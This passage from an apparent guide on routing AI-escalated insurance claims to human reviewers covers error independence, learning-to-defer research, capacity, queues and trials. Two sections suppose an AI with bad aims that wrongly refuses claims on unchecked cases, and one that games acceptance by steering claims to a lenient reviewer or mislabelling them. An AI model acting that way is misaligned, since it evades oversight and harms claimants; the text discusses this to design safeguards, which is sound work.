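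Inspections add information that neither the AI nor the reviewers have, but at $3,000 each, 50 of them cost $150,000. The insurer could instead train the reviewers or change what they see, then measure again. If nothing works, letting the AI decide is the most accurate choice for questions whose answers can be checked, but the accountable owner still has to approve the payment.

Sometimes the insurer cannot let the AI decide alone, for example because the law requires a person to decide. The insurer should then compare the reviewer's performance with and without the AI's help, rather than against the AI's accuracy alone. The g of 0.53 in *AutoAnalysis* suggests that reviewers often do better with the AI's help.

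### The case for a less accurate reviewer

A weaker reviewer can still be useful if their mistakes are independent of the AI's. In that case, the reviewer with 65% accuracy and the AI would agree on 560 of the 1,000 claims and be right on 81% of those. On the other 440, the AI would be right only 56% of the time. The insurer can therefore rely more on the answers they agree on and send the engineer to the claims they dispute. Inspecting 50 disputed claims would uncover about 22 of the AI's errors, compared with 15 if the insurer picked escalated claims at random.

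A weaker reviewer should not settle disagreements with the AI just because their errors are independent, since the AI is still right more often. Independence does help when the AI and two such reviewers vote. If all their errors are independent, the majority is right 74% of the time. But if the two reviewers always make the same mistakes, they outvote the AI whenever it disagrees with them, and accuracy falls to 65%.

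The insurer should therefore measure how independent a reviewer's errors are from the AI's before paying for the reviews. Reviewers have to judge the claims before seeing the AI's answers, and the insurer then counts the claims that both get wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 105 of the 1,000 claims. If the count is 200, the reviewer adds much less than the calculation predicted. Shared errors are likely on escalated claims because a problem such as a blurred photograph makes a claim hard for both the reviewer and the AI to judge.

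Independence also protects against failures that don't show up in an average accuracy figure. A software update might make the AI misread every photograph from a new type of phone. A reviewer who is right 65% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the phone, would disagree with the AI on most claims with those photographs and expose the pattern within days.

Another argument for keeping the weaker reviewer is that the AI may be pursuing the wrong aim. An AI whose developers rewarded it for low payouts could refuse valid claims whenever the refusal is hard to challenge. Its score on test claims can't fully remove this doubt, because it may behave differently on claims that nobody checks. Suppose the AI's accuracy on unchecked claims would be 70% if its aims are sound and 40% if they are not. The reviewer with 65% accuracy is then the better choice if the chance of bad aims exceeds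 one in six. If bad aims could cause far more harm than ordinary errors, a much smaller chance would be enough.

The argument works only if the reviewer would notice the AI's mistakes. Carla follows 60% of the AI's wrong answers, so she would be a weak safeguard. So would anyone who reads only the AI's summary of a file. Reviewers can also have the wrong aims, for instance if their manager rewards them for refusing claims.

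Even where the doubt is serious, the insurer can have the weaker reviewer judge a random 100 escalated claims a month instead of all of them, using the original files without the AI's answers, and then investigate the disagreements. This takes ten hours a month. The sample should also include some of the 9,000 claims that the AI settles itself, because an AI with the wrong aims would have no reason to escalate the claims where those aims matter.

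## Assigning cases to reviewers

Once the insurer knows which reviewers improve on the AI, it has to decide who gets each claim. The routing rule can be simple, but each refinement needs more data.

### One best reviewer, or the best for each type

The simplest rule based on measured accuracy is to send every escalated claim to the reviewer with the highest score after shrinkage. But 1,000 claims a month at six minutes each would take that reviewer about five hours every working day, and fatigue may reduce the accuracy that justified the choice. The other reviewers would also be out of practice when that person goes on holiday.

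A rule that assigns cases by type sends water damage to the reviewer who scores best on water damage and forged invoices to the reviewer who scores best on those. This helps if reviewers have different strengths. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) gives an example with two AI language models answering exam questions. LLaMa-13B was right 47% of the time overall and Cohere Small 32%, but Cohere Small did better on college chemistry.

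A reviewer's score for one type of claim is based on fewer claims than their overall score, so the insurer should start with a few broad types and split one only when reviewers' scores within it clearly differ.

### When the best reviewer is full

Suppose the insurer has 100 claims of each of two types, and two reviewers who can each take 100 claims:

| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D | C's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
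| Type 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Type 2 | 85% | 60% | 25 points |

C is more accurate on both types, so sending each claim to the more accurate person would give C all 200. Assigning C the type 1 claims, where C is most accurate, and D the type 2 claims yields 95 + 60 = 155 correct decisions. Assigning D type 1 and C type 2 yields 85 + 90 = 175. Even a random split averages 165, more than when C gets the type 1 claims.

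What matters is how much better C is than the person who would otherwise get the claim. Wu and colleagues prove that when one party is better at everything but has limited capacity, the best assignment gives that party the cases where the lead is largest. For any number of reviewers, the best rule has this form:

assign each case to the reviewer with the highest value of (chance of being right on this case − price of that reviewer's time)

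The price, which economists call a shadow price, is higher for reviewers in greater demand. If C's price is 0.15 and D's is zero, C's value is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 on type 1, below D's 0.90, and 0.70 on type 2, above D's 0.60. D is therefore assigned type 1 and C type 2. Any price for C between 0.05 and 0.25 gives the same assignment.

By the same calculation, letting C take 50 more claims would raise the total only from 175 to 177.5, because the extra claims would all be of type 1, where C's lead is small.

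As with Ines and Jonas, the overall scores are misleading. C will score 85% and D 90%, but a manager who swapped them on that basis would lose 20 correct decisions.

In practice, the insurer doesn't know at the start how accurate each reviewer is, or what penalty to apply when assigning cases so that each reviewer gets the intended share. Wu and colleagues' software learns both as cases arrive. It raises a reviewer's penalty after each case that person receives and lowers it while cases go elsewhere, so everyone ends up with roughly the intended share of the work. In one test, the reviewers were two image classifiers trained on data from different hospitals. With the work split equally, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark with advance knowledge of each classifier's strengths and no capacity limits. Another test used one person's recorded labels for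 noisy photographs alongside an image-recognition network. The learned assignment made fewer errors than random assignment with the same workloads.

Wu and colleagues also found that assigning 100 cases at a time worked slightly better than assigning them one by one, because the software could compare cases before using up anyone's capacity. An insurer with about 50 escalated claims a day could assign each morning's claims together.

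### Learning to defer

Two water claims can differ a great deal, for example if one has clear photographs and the other has none. A learned rule therefore estimates each reviewer's chance of being right on the particular claim. The research field that develops such rules is called learning to defer. Its basic rule is:

send case x to reviewer j if p_j(x) ≥ p_AI(x); otherwise keep the AI's answer

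Here, j is the reviewer with the highest chance of being right on case x, p_j(x) is that chance, and p_AI(x) is the AI's chance of being right. If the estimates for a claim are 62% for the AI, 78% for Grace and 84% for Hugo, the claim goes to Hugo. If the law requires a person to decide, the insurer leaves the AI out of the comparison.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) use a more general version that gives each reviewer a cost on each case. The cost can combine the chance of an error with the price of the review, and the case goes wherever the expected cost is lowest.

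The standard way to train such a rule works as follows:

1. The developer collects past cases with known answers, along with every reviewer's verdict on each case.
2. For each case, a model produces a score for every possible answer and for every reviewer. A formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. The developer calculates a loss, a number that is lower when the model gives large shares to the right answer and to the reviewers who got the case right.
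4. Software adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many cases.
5. On a new case, the option with the largest share wins. If that is an answer, the AI decides, and if it is a reviewer, that person does.

In symbols, the loss on one case is:

−log(share of the right answer) − Σ log(share of reviewer j), summed over the reviewers who were right

Developers use this loss as a substitute for the number of errors, which makes it a surrogate loss. They need a substitute because a tiny adjustment to the model usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust.

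Mao and colleagues distinguish two ways of training. In the single-stage approach, one model learns both to answer cases and to choose who decides. In the two-stage approach, the developer starts with a finished AI and trains only a separate router, which treats the AI as one more reviewer. This suits an insurer that buys its AI from a supplier.

Step 1 would take 1,000 hours of reviewers' time if five reviewers each judged 2,000 claims at six minutes a claim. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one reviewer about each training case and concentrates on cases where plausible routing rules disagree. It matched the accuracy of the standard method with less than 40% of the queries. With this method, the insurer would need at most 200 hours of reviewers' time. The method saves only reviewers' time, because it still needs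 the right answer to every training case. The proof that it needs few queries also assumes that, for every case, at least one reviewer is right, which is doubtful because some claims may mislead everybody.

The field's main guarantees concern the surrogate loss. A surrogate is "Bayes-consistent" if minimising it also produces the best possible routing rule, provided the model can represent every possible rule. Real models are more limited, so Mao and colleagues also prove that if a limited model can represent a rule that makes no errors, minimising their surrogate finds such a rule. Neither guarantee establishes how many claims the insurer needs. Both also assume that future claims and reviewers resemble those in the training data, and that the recorded answers are right.

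An insurer with a few hundred claims per reviewer can use a simpler method, the basic version from Wu and colleagues. It fits one logistic regression per reviewer to predict, from a few features of a case, whether that person will get it right.

### Why more reviewers can make training worse

A larger pool of reviewers should never hurt, because a perfect rule could ignore the newcomers. But Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that it can hurt the standard single-stage method. The shares have to add up to 1, and every accurate reviewer claims part of the total. The ideal share of an answer is:

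probability of the answer / (1 + sum of all reviewers' accuracies)

For example, a claim might have a 70% probability of being a slow leak and a 30% probability of being a burst pipe, with every reviewer right 80% of the time. With one reviewer, the shares of the two answers are 39% and 17%, a gap of 22 percentage points. With ten, they are 7.8% and 3.3%, a gap of less than five points. The smaller gap makes it harder for the model to learn which answer is more likely, so its own accuracy falls.

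Liu and colleagues first tested this with simulated experts on dog breeds. Increasing the number of experts from 4 to 20 raised the system's overall error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%, although each new expert added knowledge. With the recorded labels of human experts on two sets of images, going from two experts to eight also raised the error rate, from 15.2% to 16.7% on one set and from 1.3% to 3.4% on the other.

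Their remedy changes step 3 so that, for each training case, the loss rewards only the reviewer the model currently ranks highest among those who were right. With this change, the error rate for dog breeds stayed between 41% and 42% however many experts there were. On the human labels, it fell from 15.2% to 13.4% on the first set but still rose from 1.2% to 2.0% on the second.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which one existing method ended up deferring every case in a test with five AI models as the experts. An insurer should therefore compare any learned rule with the simple rule that assigns cases by type before using it. Liu and colleagues studied only methods that train the AI and the routing together. A two-stage router, which is trained after the AI, would at least leave the AI's own accuracy intact.

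### Reviewers who come, go and change

A rule trained once on old records goes out of date as people join, leave, improve or tire. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that keeps learning while it assigns cases. It considers only the reviewers available at that moment. After each case it learns only whether the chosen party was right, so it sometimes chooses at random to learn about the others. In the version with the main guarantee, the share of random choices falls from half at the start to 10% at the 1,000th case and 5% at the 8,000th.

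The guarantee limits regret, the total extra cost compared with the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Regret grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two-thirds, so the bound on regret per case halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. The proof assumes that one simple (linear) rule does as well on every case as the best such rule for that case alone, which is unlikely to hold for real claims. In the main experiment, the rule sorted 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts whose knowledge and availability changed, and it mostly chose experts who were right. In a smaller test with human labels for images, it beat a rule based on the AI's confidence.

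*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examines how people's accuracy changes within a working session. Using the recorded answers of three people who had each labelled 200 images, the researchers compared a rule that took account of time with one that didn't. The time-aware rule raised the system's accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations of the same people, most of the gain came from knowing when each person's accuracy usually dropped, and up-to-date feedback added at most 0.36 points. This suggests an insurer could get much of the benefit from a timetable, for instance by giving a reviewer the hardest claims in the morning. Feedback mattered more when a simulated person departed from their usual pattern.

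None of these experiments assigned live cases to people at work. Recorded answers show how accurate people were, but not how they would react to a rule that sends them only hard cases.

### Reviewers with queues

A claim that waits three days for the best reviewer has a cost that the basic rule ignores. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate when an AI should pass a question to experts who already have a backlog. The best policy defers only if:

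cost of a wrong answer × chance that the AI is wrong > cost of a review + cost of the extra waiting it causes

In the experiments, a wrong answer carried a penalty of 1 and a review carried a penalty of 0.25. If there were no penalty for waiting, the system should defer to a reviewer whenever the AI's chance of being right was below 75%. With the waiting penalties used in the experiments, the threshold was never above about 69%, and it fell as the queue grew.

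The system that Saketos and colleagues study learns how accurate the AI is only from the questions it defers. If the AI's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may accept all later answers at that level and never discover that many are wrong. They avoid this by having the system assume that the AI is unreliable until enough reviews show otherwise. On medical exam questions, where the AI's confidence was almost uninformative, a rule that treated this confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of their best version. The experts were simulated and always right, so the results concern when to defer, not which expert to choose.

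The insurer can apply the same reasoning to its choice between reviewers. Suppose Hugo is right on 84% of such claims but has a three-day queue, while Grace is right on 78% and is available today. If a wrong decision costs $2,000, Hugo's higher accuracy saves an average of $120 per claim, so the claim should wait for him only if a three-day delay costs less than that.

Reviewers' workloads also need a limit. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time, and tracking how long cases have been waiting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that an escalation percentage is an operating policy only if it comes with the expected number of cases. A rule that escalates 10% of claims sends reviewers 1,000 cases in a normal month of 10,000 claims, but 1,500 if a storm raises the total to 15,000. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via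 Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds upper and lower limits on human workload into the training.

### One reviewer, a pair or a panel

The rules so far choose one person per claim. The insurer could instead ask three people and follow the majority. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Best reviewer alone | Two colleagues, each | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% |
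| 90% | 80% | 92.8% |
| 90% | 75% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 65% | 83.2% |

With p for the best reviewer's accuracy and q for each colleague's, the majority beats the best reviewer if:

(q / (1 − q))² > p / (1 − p)

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so each colleague needs odds better than 3 to 1, or more than 75% accuracy. Pooling therefore works well when reviewers are about equally accurate, and also when the insurer can't yet tell who is best. When one reviewer is far more accurate than the others, a simple vote lets weaker colleagues overrule the right answer. The insurer could give the best reviewer's vote more weight, but in the last row of the table, the right weights would mean following that person every time.

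Shared errors reduce the gain from majority voting. If three reviewers with 80% accuracy always give the same answer on half the claims, the majority is right on only 84.8% overall. Reviewers should judge separately, as on a re-review panel.

Two reviewers, with a third deciding only when they disagree, can match the accuracy of a panel of three with less work. Two independent reviewers with 80% accuracy agree on 680 of 1,000 claims and are right on 94% of those. If a third reviewer with the same accuracy settles the other 320, the total is 896 correct decisions, the same as with a majority vote of three, but with 2,320 reviews instead of 3,000. Compared with a single review of each claim, this takes 132 extra hours and prevents 96 errors, or about 80 minutes per error prevented.

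If C and D both judged every claim they received, their 200 reviews would cover only 100 of the 200 claims. An insurer with little spare capacity should first match claims to reviewers, which requires no extra reviews, and then use any remaining hours for second opinions where the first reviewer is unsure or the sum is large.

### Why some cases should go to others at random

Always assigning cases by current scores produces no new data on the reviewers who are passed over. In the best assignment, D never sees a type 2 claim. If D's accuracy on type 2 rose from 60% to 90%, the best assignment would reverse and yield 95 + 90 = 185 correct decisions, but the insurer would have no way of noticing D's improvement. Mou and colleagues point out the same problem with reviewers who tire, because a system that rarely uses someone can't detect when that person has recovered.

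To remedy this, the insurer could pick five claims of each type at random in every 200 and swap them between C and D. On average, correct decisions would fall from 175 to 174. The insurer would get five type 2 verdicts from D in every 200 claims, or 60 a year if it handles 200 a month, though it would still need to learn the right answers. Software should pick the claims, so that a supervisor can't give D only the simpler ones.

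Capacity limits help a little because they force the insurer to use every reviewer. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, software that always followed its current estimates did about as well as software that deliberately explored. But capacity limits only guarantee that D gets some work, which may not include any type 2 claims.

Random allocation also prepares successors, because a trainee who never gets a hard claim can't take over when C leaves. In the meantime, the insurer can have the trainee judge some of C's claims separately, without the verdict counting, and then show the trainee C's reasoning and, once it is known, the right answer. This takes extra time but keeps the trainee's mistakes from affecting decisions.

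Experienced reviewers need practice too. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on automation and argue that overseeing AI gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system automates, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. They recommend rotating overseers and setting up work that preserves their skills. Their position paper does not measure how much rotation helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that listing someone as a backup in an escalation table does not preserve their skill.

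The insurer should therefore have everyone on its list of reviewers judge real claims every month. Some of these should be ordinary claims that the AI would normally settle, which reviewers judge without seeing its answer, so that they remember what an ordinary burst-pipe claim looks like. The insurer can leave very large claims out of the random share, but it will then learn less about who should judge them.

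### Who controls the routing rule

An AI should not choose who reviews its answers. Carla, who overrides few of the AI's answers, and David, who overrides many, each make 194 errors on 1,000 escalated claims. But Carla accepts 866 of the AI's answers and David only 614. If the supplier trains or rewards the AI according to how often reviewers accept its answers, the AI could raise its acceptance rate from 61% to 87% by sending every claim to Carla instead of David. Its answers would be no better, and probably nobody would catch the 180 wrong ones that Carla accepts. The AI could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards acceptance favours whatever raises it.

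*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which an AI agent that wants human input sends its request to an orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents, and the orchestrator decides whether to involve a person. Certain predefined actions trigger a review whether or not the agent asks, and the orchestrator can also start one when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. An insurer can extend this design by having separate software choose the reviewer. However, giving that choice to the orchestrator would not help if the orchestrator is itself an AI model that benefits from quick approvals.

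Single-stage learning to defer conflicts with this separation, because the same model answers the case and picks the reviewer. A two-stage router is safer, provided its developer trains it on independently checked answers. If the developer instead treats whatever the reviewer decided after seeing the AI's suggestion as correct, the router will learn to prefer reviewers who agree with the AI.

The AI can still influence a separate router through the information it supplies. If it labels a suspicious claim as "routine water damage", the claim may go to a lenient reviewer. Where possible, the router should take the claim type from the policyholder's form or another system. The AI should not see reviewers' scores or the staff rota, because it could use them to hold back a claim until Carla is on duty.

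People can also misuse the rule. A head of claims under pressure to cut costs could send expensive claims to reviewers who often refuse them. Under the two-role design, the owner already decides what to do with a verdict, and letting the owner also choose who gives it would undo the separation between the roles. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on payouts should approve changes to the rule, and the software should log each change and every manual reassignment.

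## Testing the routing before and after it goes live

A routing rule can perform well on the records used to build it but poorly on new claims. Before relying on it, the insurer can test the scores on claims that weren't used to set them, replay the rule on past claims, and then run a randomised trial on new ones. The later tests cost more but depend on fewer assumptions.

### Splitting the record in two

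The insurer divides each reviewer's claims with known answers into two sets. It ranks the reviewers using only the first set, then measures their accuracy on the second.

The top scores will usually fall on the second set, because choosing the highest scorers also selects for luck. If ten reviewers with the spread of ability assumed earlier each judge 100 claims per set, the best three on the first set will typically average about 88% there but only 85% to 86% on the second. The insurer should expect the lower figure in the real queue. This effect, called regression to the mean, also raises low scores, so the three weakest reviewers on the first set will usually score higher on the second without any training.

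Regression to the mean can also create a false correlation. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether weak reviewers gain most from seeing the AI's answer, but the answer actually makes no difference to anyone. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time has a bad run and scores 70% without the AI, then scores about 80% with it, an apparent gain of 10 points. An equally accurate colleague who was lucky and scored 90% without the AI seems to lose 10 points. The AI therefore appears to help weak reviewers and harm strong ones. The insurer can avoid this mistake by using one set of claims to find the weak reviewers and another to measure the gain, as Yu and colleagues did after finding that a single set produced a strong but false correlation.

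The second set should contain the later claims, because the rule must work on future ones. Related claims, such as those from one housing estate, belong in the same set. Chatrath and colleagues freeze their rule before looking at the held-out cases and require a new test on new cases after any later change, so an insurer that adjusts the rule after seeing the second set needs a third. They also require the lower confidence bound, not just the average, to reach the target. If the chosen reviewers get 340 of 400 held-out claims right, they score 85%, but the 95% lower bound is about 82%, so the rule would pass a target of 80% but fail one of 83%.

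### Replaying the rule on past claims

A replay estimates how the whole rule would have performed. For each past claim, the insurer looks up which reviewer the new rule would have chosen. If that reviewer judged the claim, the insurer can use their verdict.

Averaging only these matching claims can mislead, because the old rule may have produced many more matches for one type of claim than for another. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving each past verdict a weight:

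weight = chance that the new rule gives this claim to this reviewer / chance that the old rule did

Take reviewers C and D from the earlier example, with 100 claims of each type. The old rule sent a random 80% of type 1 claims to C and a random 80% of type 2 claims to D. The new rule sends all type 1 claims to D and all type 2 claims to C.

| Past claims | Number | Right | Weight | Weighted right answers |
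|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, judged by C | 80 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 1, judged by D | 20 | 18 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 90 |
| Type 2, judged by C | 20 | 17 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 85 |
| Type 2, judged by D | 80 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

The old rule produced 159 right answers, and the replay estimate for the new one is 175. But this estimate uses only 40 verdicts, each counted five times, so its margin of error is about 20 claims either way. The insurer would need several times as many past claims to be confident of an improvement.

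The method fails if the old rule never sent type 2 claims to C, because the old chance is then zero, so the formula divides by zero and there are no verdicts to weight. More past claims of the same kind would not help. An insurer that has always sent suspected forgeries to the head of claims has this problem.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) estimated how other assignment rules would have done at a workshop with 95 papers and a conference with 8,450. They could do this because the assignments were partly random. The organisers had capped the chance of any reviewer getting any particular paper at about one half, to stop colluding reviewers from securing each other's papers. Where the old rule could never have made a match, the researchers calculated bounds instead of a single estimate.

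The most cautious bounds assume the worst and best possible outcomes. In the insurer's case, C might get anything from 0 to 100 of the type 2 claims right, so the new rule's total would lie between 90 and 190 out of 200, a range too wide to be useful. Narrower bounds need assumptions, for example that a reviewer who suits a paper better on every recorded measure does at least as well as one who suits it less well. Saveski and colleagues checked this assumption on the reviews they had, and it held for only 76% to 80% of the comparisons.

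Peer reviewers rated their own expertise higher when the assignment gave more weight to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's own work. Randomizing the assignments lowered these ratings very little. Because these are self-ratings, they do not show that the reviews were more accurate.

The random share of claims that keeps reviewers' scores up to date also allows a later replay if the insurer records the chance each reviewer had of getting each claim. The insurer can instead have every reviewer judge the same test claims. *PeerReview4All* (2018), which proposes a way of assigning papers to reviewers, describes a similar experiment in which 80 crowd workers identified the countries of 60 flags. With everyone's answers on file, researchers can score any assignment rule without weighting. Having ten reviewers each judge 60 claims, at six minutes per claim, would take 60 hours in total.

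Even a good replay assumes that people will follow the new rule. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a test at Meta, where software suggests colleagues to review code changes. To spread the work, the company moved less busy people up the list. In a replay of 1.2 million past reviews, this reduced the top-ranked reviewer's workload by 73%, but the share of reviews done by the top-ranked person fell by 21 percentage points. In a live trial with 28,000 engineers, the falls were only 18% and 5 points. When the top suggestion was someone with time but too little expertise, engineers chose a person further down. Claims supervisors who can reassign claims by hand could do the same.

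### A randomised trial

In a trial, software randomly assigns each new escalated claim to one of three groups. In the first, the claim goes to the reviewer with the best score for that type of claim, within capacity limits. In the second, it goes to the most senior person available, and in the third, to a random reviewer from the list. The third group shows whether the scores are useful. If routing by score beats routing by rank but only equals random assignment, the gain came from moving claims away from managers, and the insurer could stop scoring reviewers.

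The number of claims needed in each arm depends on the two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, that the insurer wants to tell apart:

claims per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from conventionally accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and requiring an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power).

| Accuracies to tell apart | Claims per arm |
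|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 |
| 80% and 83% | 2,600 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 |

At 1,000 escalated claims a month, a trial with 900 claims per arm takes just under two months with two arms and just under three months with three. If all three comparisons matter equally, the insurer should use a stricter significance threshold, which means about 1,200 claims per arm. It can avoid needing the larger sample by naming routing by measured accuracy against routing by rank as the main comparison.

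Finding the right answers takes the most time. A panel of three that spends 30 minutes each on 1,800 claims needs 2,700 hours. The insurer can save most of this time by sending about 900 claims to two people each, the one with the best score and the one with the highest rank. Both judge the claim separately, and a random draw decides whose verdict counts. If the only choices are to pay or refuse, reviewers who agree are either both right or both wrong, so the panel needs to judge only the claims on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, there would be about 260 of these, which would take the panel about 400 hours. But because every claim goes to both reviewers, the insurer cannot use this design to measure how either rule would affect waiting times.

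The insurer could also compare errors without a panel, using only the outcomes of paid claims, because claims are assigned at random, as in the comparison of Elena and Farid. This measure is noisier, so it needs more claims. If 60% of claims are valid, telling 80% accuracy from 85% takes about 2,400 claims per arm, or nearly five months for two arms.

If the rank arm sends nearly every claim to one head of claims, the result reflects that person as much as it reflects rank. An insurer with several managers should therefore include all of them.

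### What to fix in advance

Before each trial at Meta, the team chose goal measures, which it hoped to improve, and guardrail measures, which must not get worse. The guardrails included how long a change waited for review and how long reviewers looked at it. A drop in viewing time could mean that reviewers were approving changes without reading them. A bad result on a guardrail could end the trial early.

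An insurer could write down the following before the first claim:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of claims decided correctly, according to a panel that does not know which arm a claim was in |
| Costs | A wrongful refusal counts as two wrongful payments; reviewers' hours count at their hourly cost |
| Delay | The average wait may rise by no more than one day |
| Subgroups | Water damage and suspected forgeries, and no others |
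| Stopping rule | One check halfway; stop if p < 0.001 or if the delay limit is broken |

The number of subgroups needs a limit because some can differ by chance. If the two rules were equally good and the insurer tested 20 unrelated subgroups, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Similarly, checking the results five times and stopping at the first significant one would raise the risk of a false finding from 5% to about 14%. A single early check with a very strict threshold adds almost nothing to the risk.

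### What field trials have found

No published randomised trial appears to have compared routing AI escalations by reviewers' measured accuracy with routing them by rank. The nearest evidence comes from software, schools and child protection.

Rigby and colleagues ran two other trials at Meta. In one, with 82,000 code changes, a new recommender raised the share of changes reviewed by one of its top three suggestions from 59% to 73%. It relied mostly on how long people had spent viewing the author's earlier changes and how many reviews they had been assigned, not on how often their reviews were right. The other trial covered changes that 12,500 engineers had sent to a whole team. When the software also named one of the top three candidates at random, the time in review fell by 11.6%, but reviewers spent no less time on each change. An insurer should therefore send each claim to a named person,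 even if it has no scores for its reviewers yet. None of the Meta trials measured whether reviewers found more faults.

A trial in Houston schools came closer to routing by measured performance. In *The “Pupil” Factory*, Fryer (2018) tested whether primary school pupils learn more when teachers specialise in the subjects they teach best. According to NBER's *Teacher Specialization and Production of Human Capital*, 25 of the 50 schools used specialised teachers, and head teachers assigned subjects based partly on estimates of how much each teacher had raised test scores. Compared with the other schools, combined maths and reading scores fell by 0.11 standard deviations a year, attendance was lower and suspensions were more likely. Fryer argues that less efficient teaching outweighed the benefit of matching teachers to their strengths.

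A specialised teacher has less time with each pupil, but a claims reviewer usually sees a policyholder's file only once, so the harm may not carry over to most claims. It could if one reviewer normally follows a long dispute from start to finish. The trial also shows why a sensible calculation of who is best at what still needs to be tested.

*Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the study most like measured routing, is a simulation based on records of child maltreatment investigations in Michigan from 2008 to 2016. Cases there go to the next investigator in a rotation, so assignment is close to random, which avoids the gaps that make a replay fail. The researchers divided cases into high and low risk and estimated how well each investigator judged each kind. In the simulation, assigning cases by these estimates reduced unnecessary foster care placements by up to 14%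 and also reduced the number of maltreated children left at home. Nobody has tried the new assignment in practice, and Meta's experience suggests that the real gain could be smaller.

Randomised trials are possible even with decisions as serious as these. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. The trial gave supervisors an algorithm's risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score reduced later reports of maltreatment, but the trial did not change who made the decision.

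### When an AI update makes scores stale

An update can change which claims the AI escalates and what mistakes it makes, so a reviewer's record with the old version may not predict how well they will do with the new one. Before the release, the insurer can run the new version on last month's claims and count how many enter or leave the escalated group. If few do, the verdicts that reviewers gave before seeing the AI's answer are still useful. Either way, the insurer needs to remeasure how often reviewers follow or override the AI.

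Seeded claims with answers from the new version can reveal a drop in accuracy. If they make up 3% of 1,000 escalated claims, the whole team judges only 30 a month, too few to distinguish a real decline from chance variation. The insurer could use 100 in the month after an update, which would take seven extra hours of review. If the team used to get 85% of them right, the insurer should run a retest when the team gets 78 or fewer right. This threshold would detect a fall to 75% about four times in five and give a false alarm after about one update in 25. During the retest, the insurer can assign claims to whichever competent reviewers are available.

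### Reviewers who adapt to the scoring

A reviewer who recognises seeded claims can take extra care over those alone. To detect this, the insurer can compare each reviewer's results on seeded claims with their results on ordinary claims that a panel judges again. Suppose a reviewer spends 11 minutes on each seeded claim and is right 95% of the time, but spends five minutes on each ordinary claim and is right 80% of the time. Easier seeded claims could explain the higher accuracy, but they should not take twice as long. The insurer should replace the seeded claims with new ones from recent files, and use only the panel's results for routing until then.

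Reviewers can also protect their scores by handing back hard claims, so the insurer should track the share of assigned claims that each person returns, by type. Saveski and colleagues faced a similar problem with missing reviews. When a reviewer submitted none, they assumed that the reason had nothing to do with the papers. When a reviewer submitted only some, they allowed for the possibility that the missing reviews would have been unusually bad or good. An insurer can treat returned claims the same way. A reviewer who receives 20 claims, returns two and gets 17 of the other 18 right has a raw score of 94%, but the score on all 20 could be anything from 85% to 95%. The insurer should use the lower figure unless the reviewer had a good reason for returning the claims, such as knowing the policyholder.

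Some reviewers may prefer a lower score, because a high one brings them more difficult work. One warning sign is that a reviewer's accuracy on claims of equal difficulty falls soon after they start receiving more hard ones. Fatigue could also cause this. Counting a hard claim as more than one claim in the workload helps with both fatigue and the incentive to score low.

### Overload of the best reviewer

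The insurer can spot overload early by tracking the age of the oldest claim in a reviewer's queue and the number of verdicts the reviewer gives per hour. Reid and colleagues warn that overload can go unnoticed for a long time before it lets a specific failure through, so a lack of complaints should not reassure the insurer. If Hugo speeds up from 10 to 15 claims an hour while his queue grows, the insurer should lower his limit without waiting for his accuracy to fall.

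The software can also make busy people less likely to get the next claim. In the Meta trial on workload, it used this formula:

adjusted score = score / e^(0.1 × workload)

It reordered only the five best candidates, so an unsuitable person could not rank first just by being idle. The factor of 0.1 needs care. If the insurer measured workload in days of waiting claims, a two-day queue would lower Hugo's score from 84% to 69%, and the claim would go to Grace, who is right 78% of the time and free today. Whether that is a good choice depends on how much harm the delay would do.

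### Staff resistance

The clearest measure of resistance is how often supervisors change an assignment by hand. At Meta, the share of code changes for which engineers picked the top suggestion fell from 30% to 20% when the software began to favour less busy people. Supervisors may have good reasons for a change, so the insurer should ask for them and compare the accuracy of changed and unchanged assignments. Transfer requests and resignations are also signs of resistance, but they take longer to appear.

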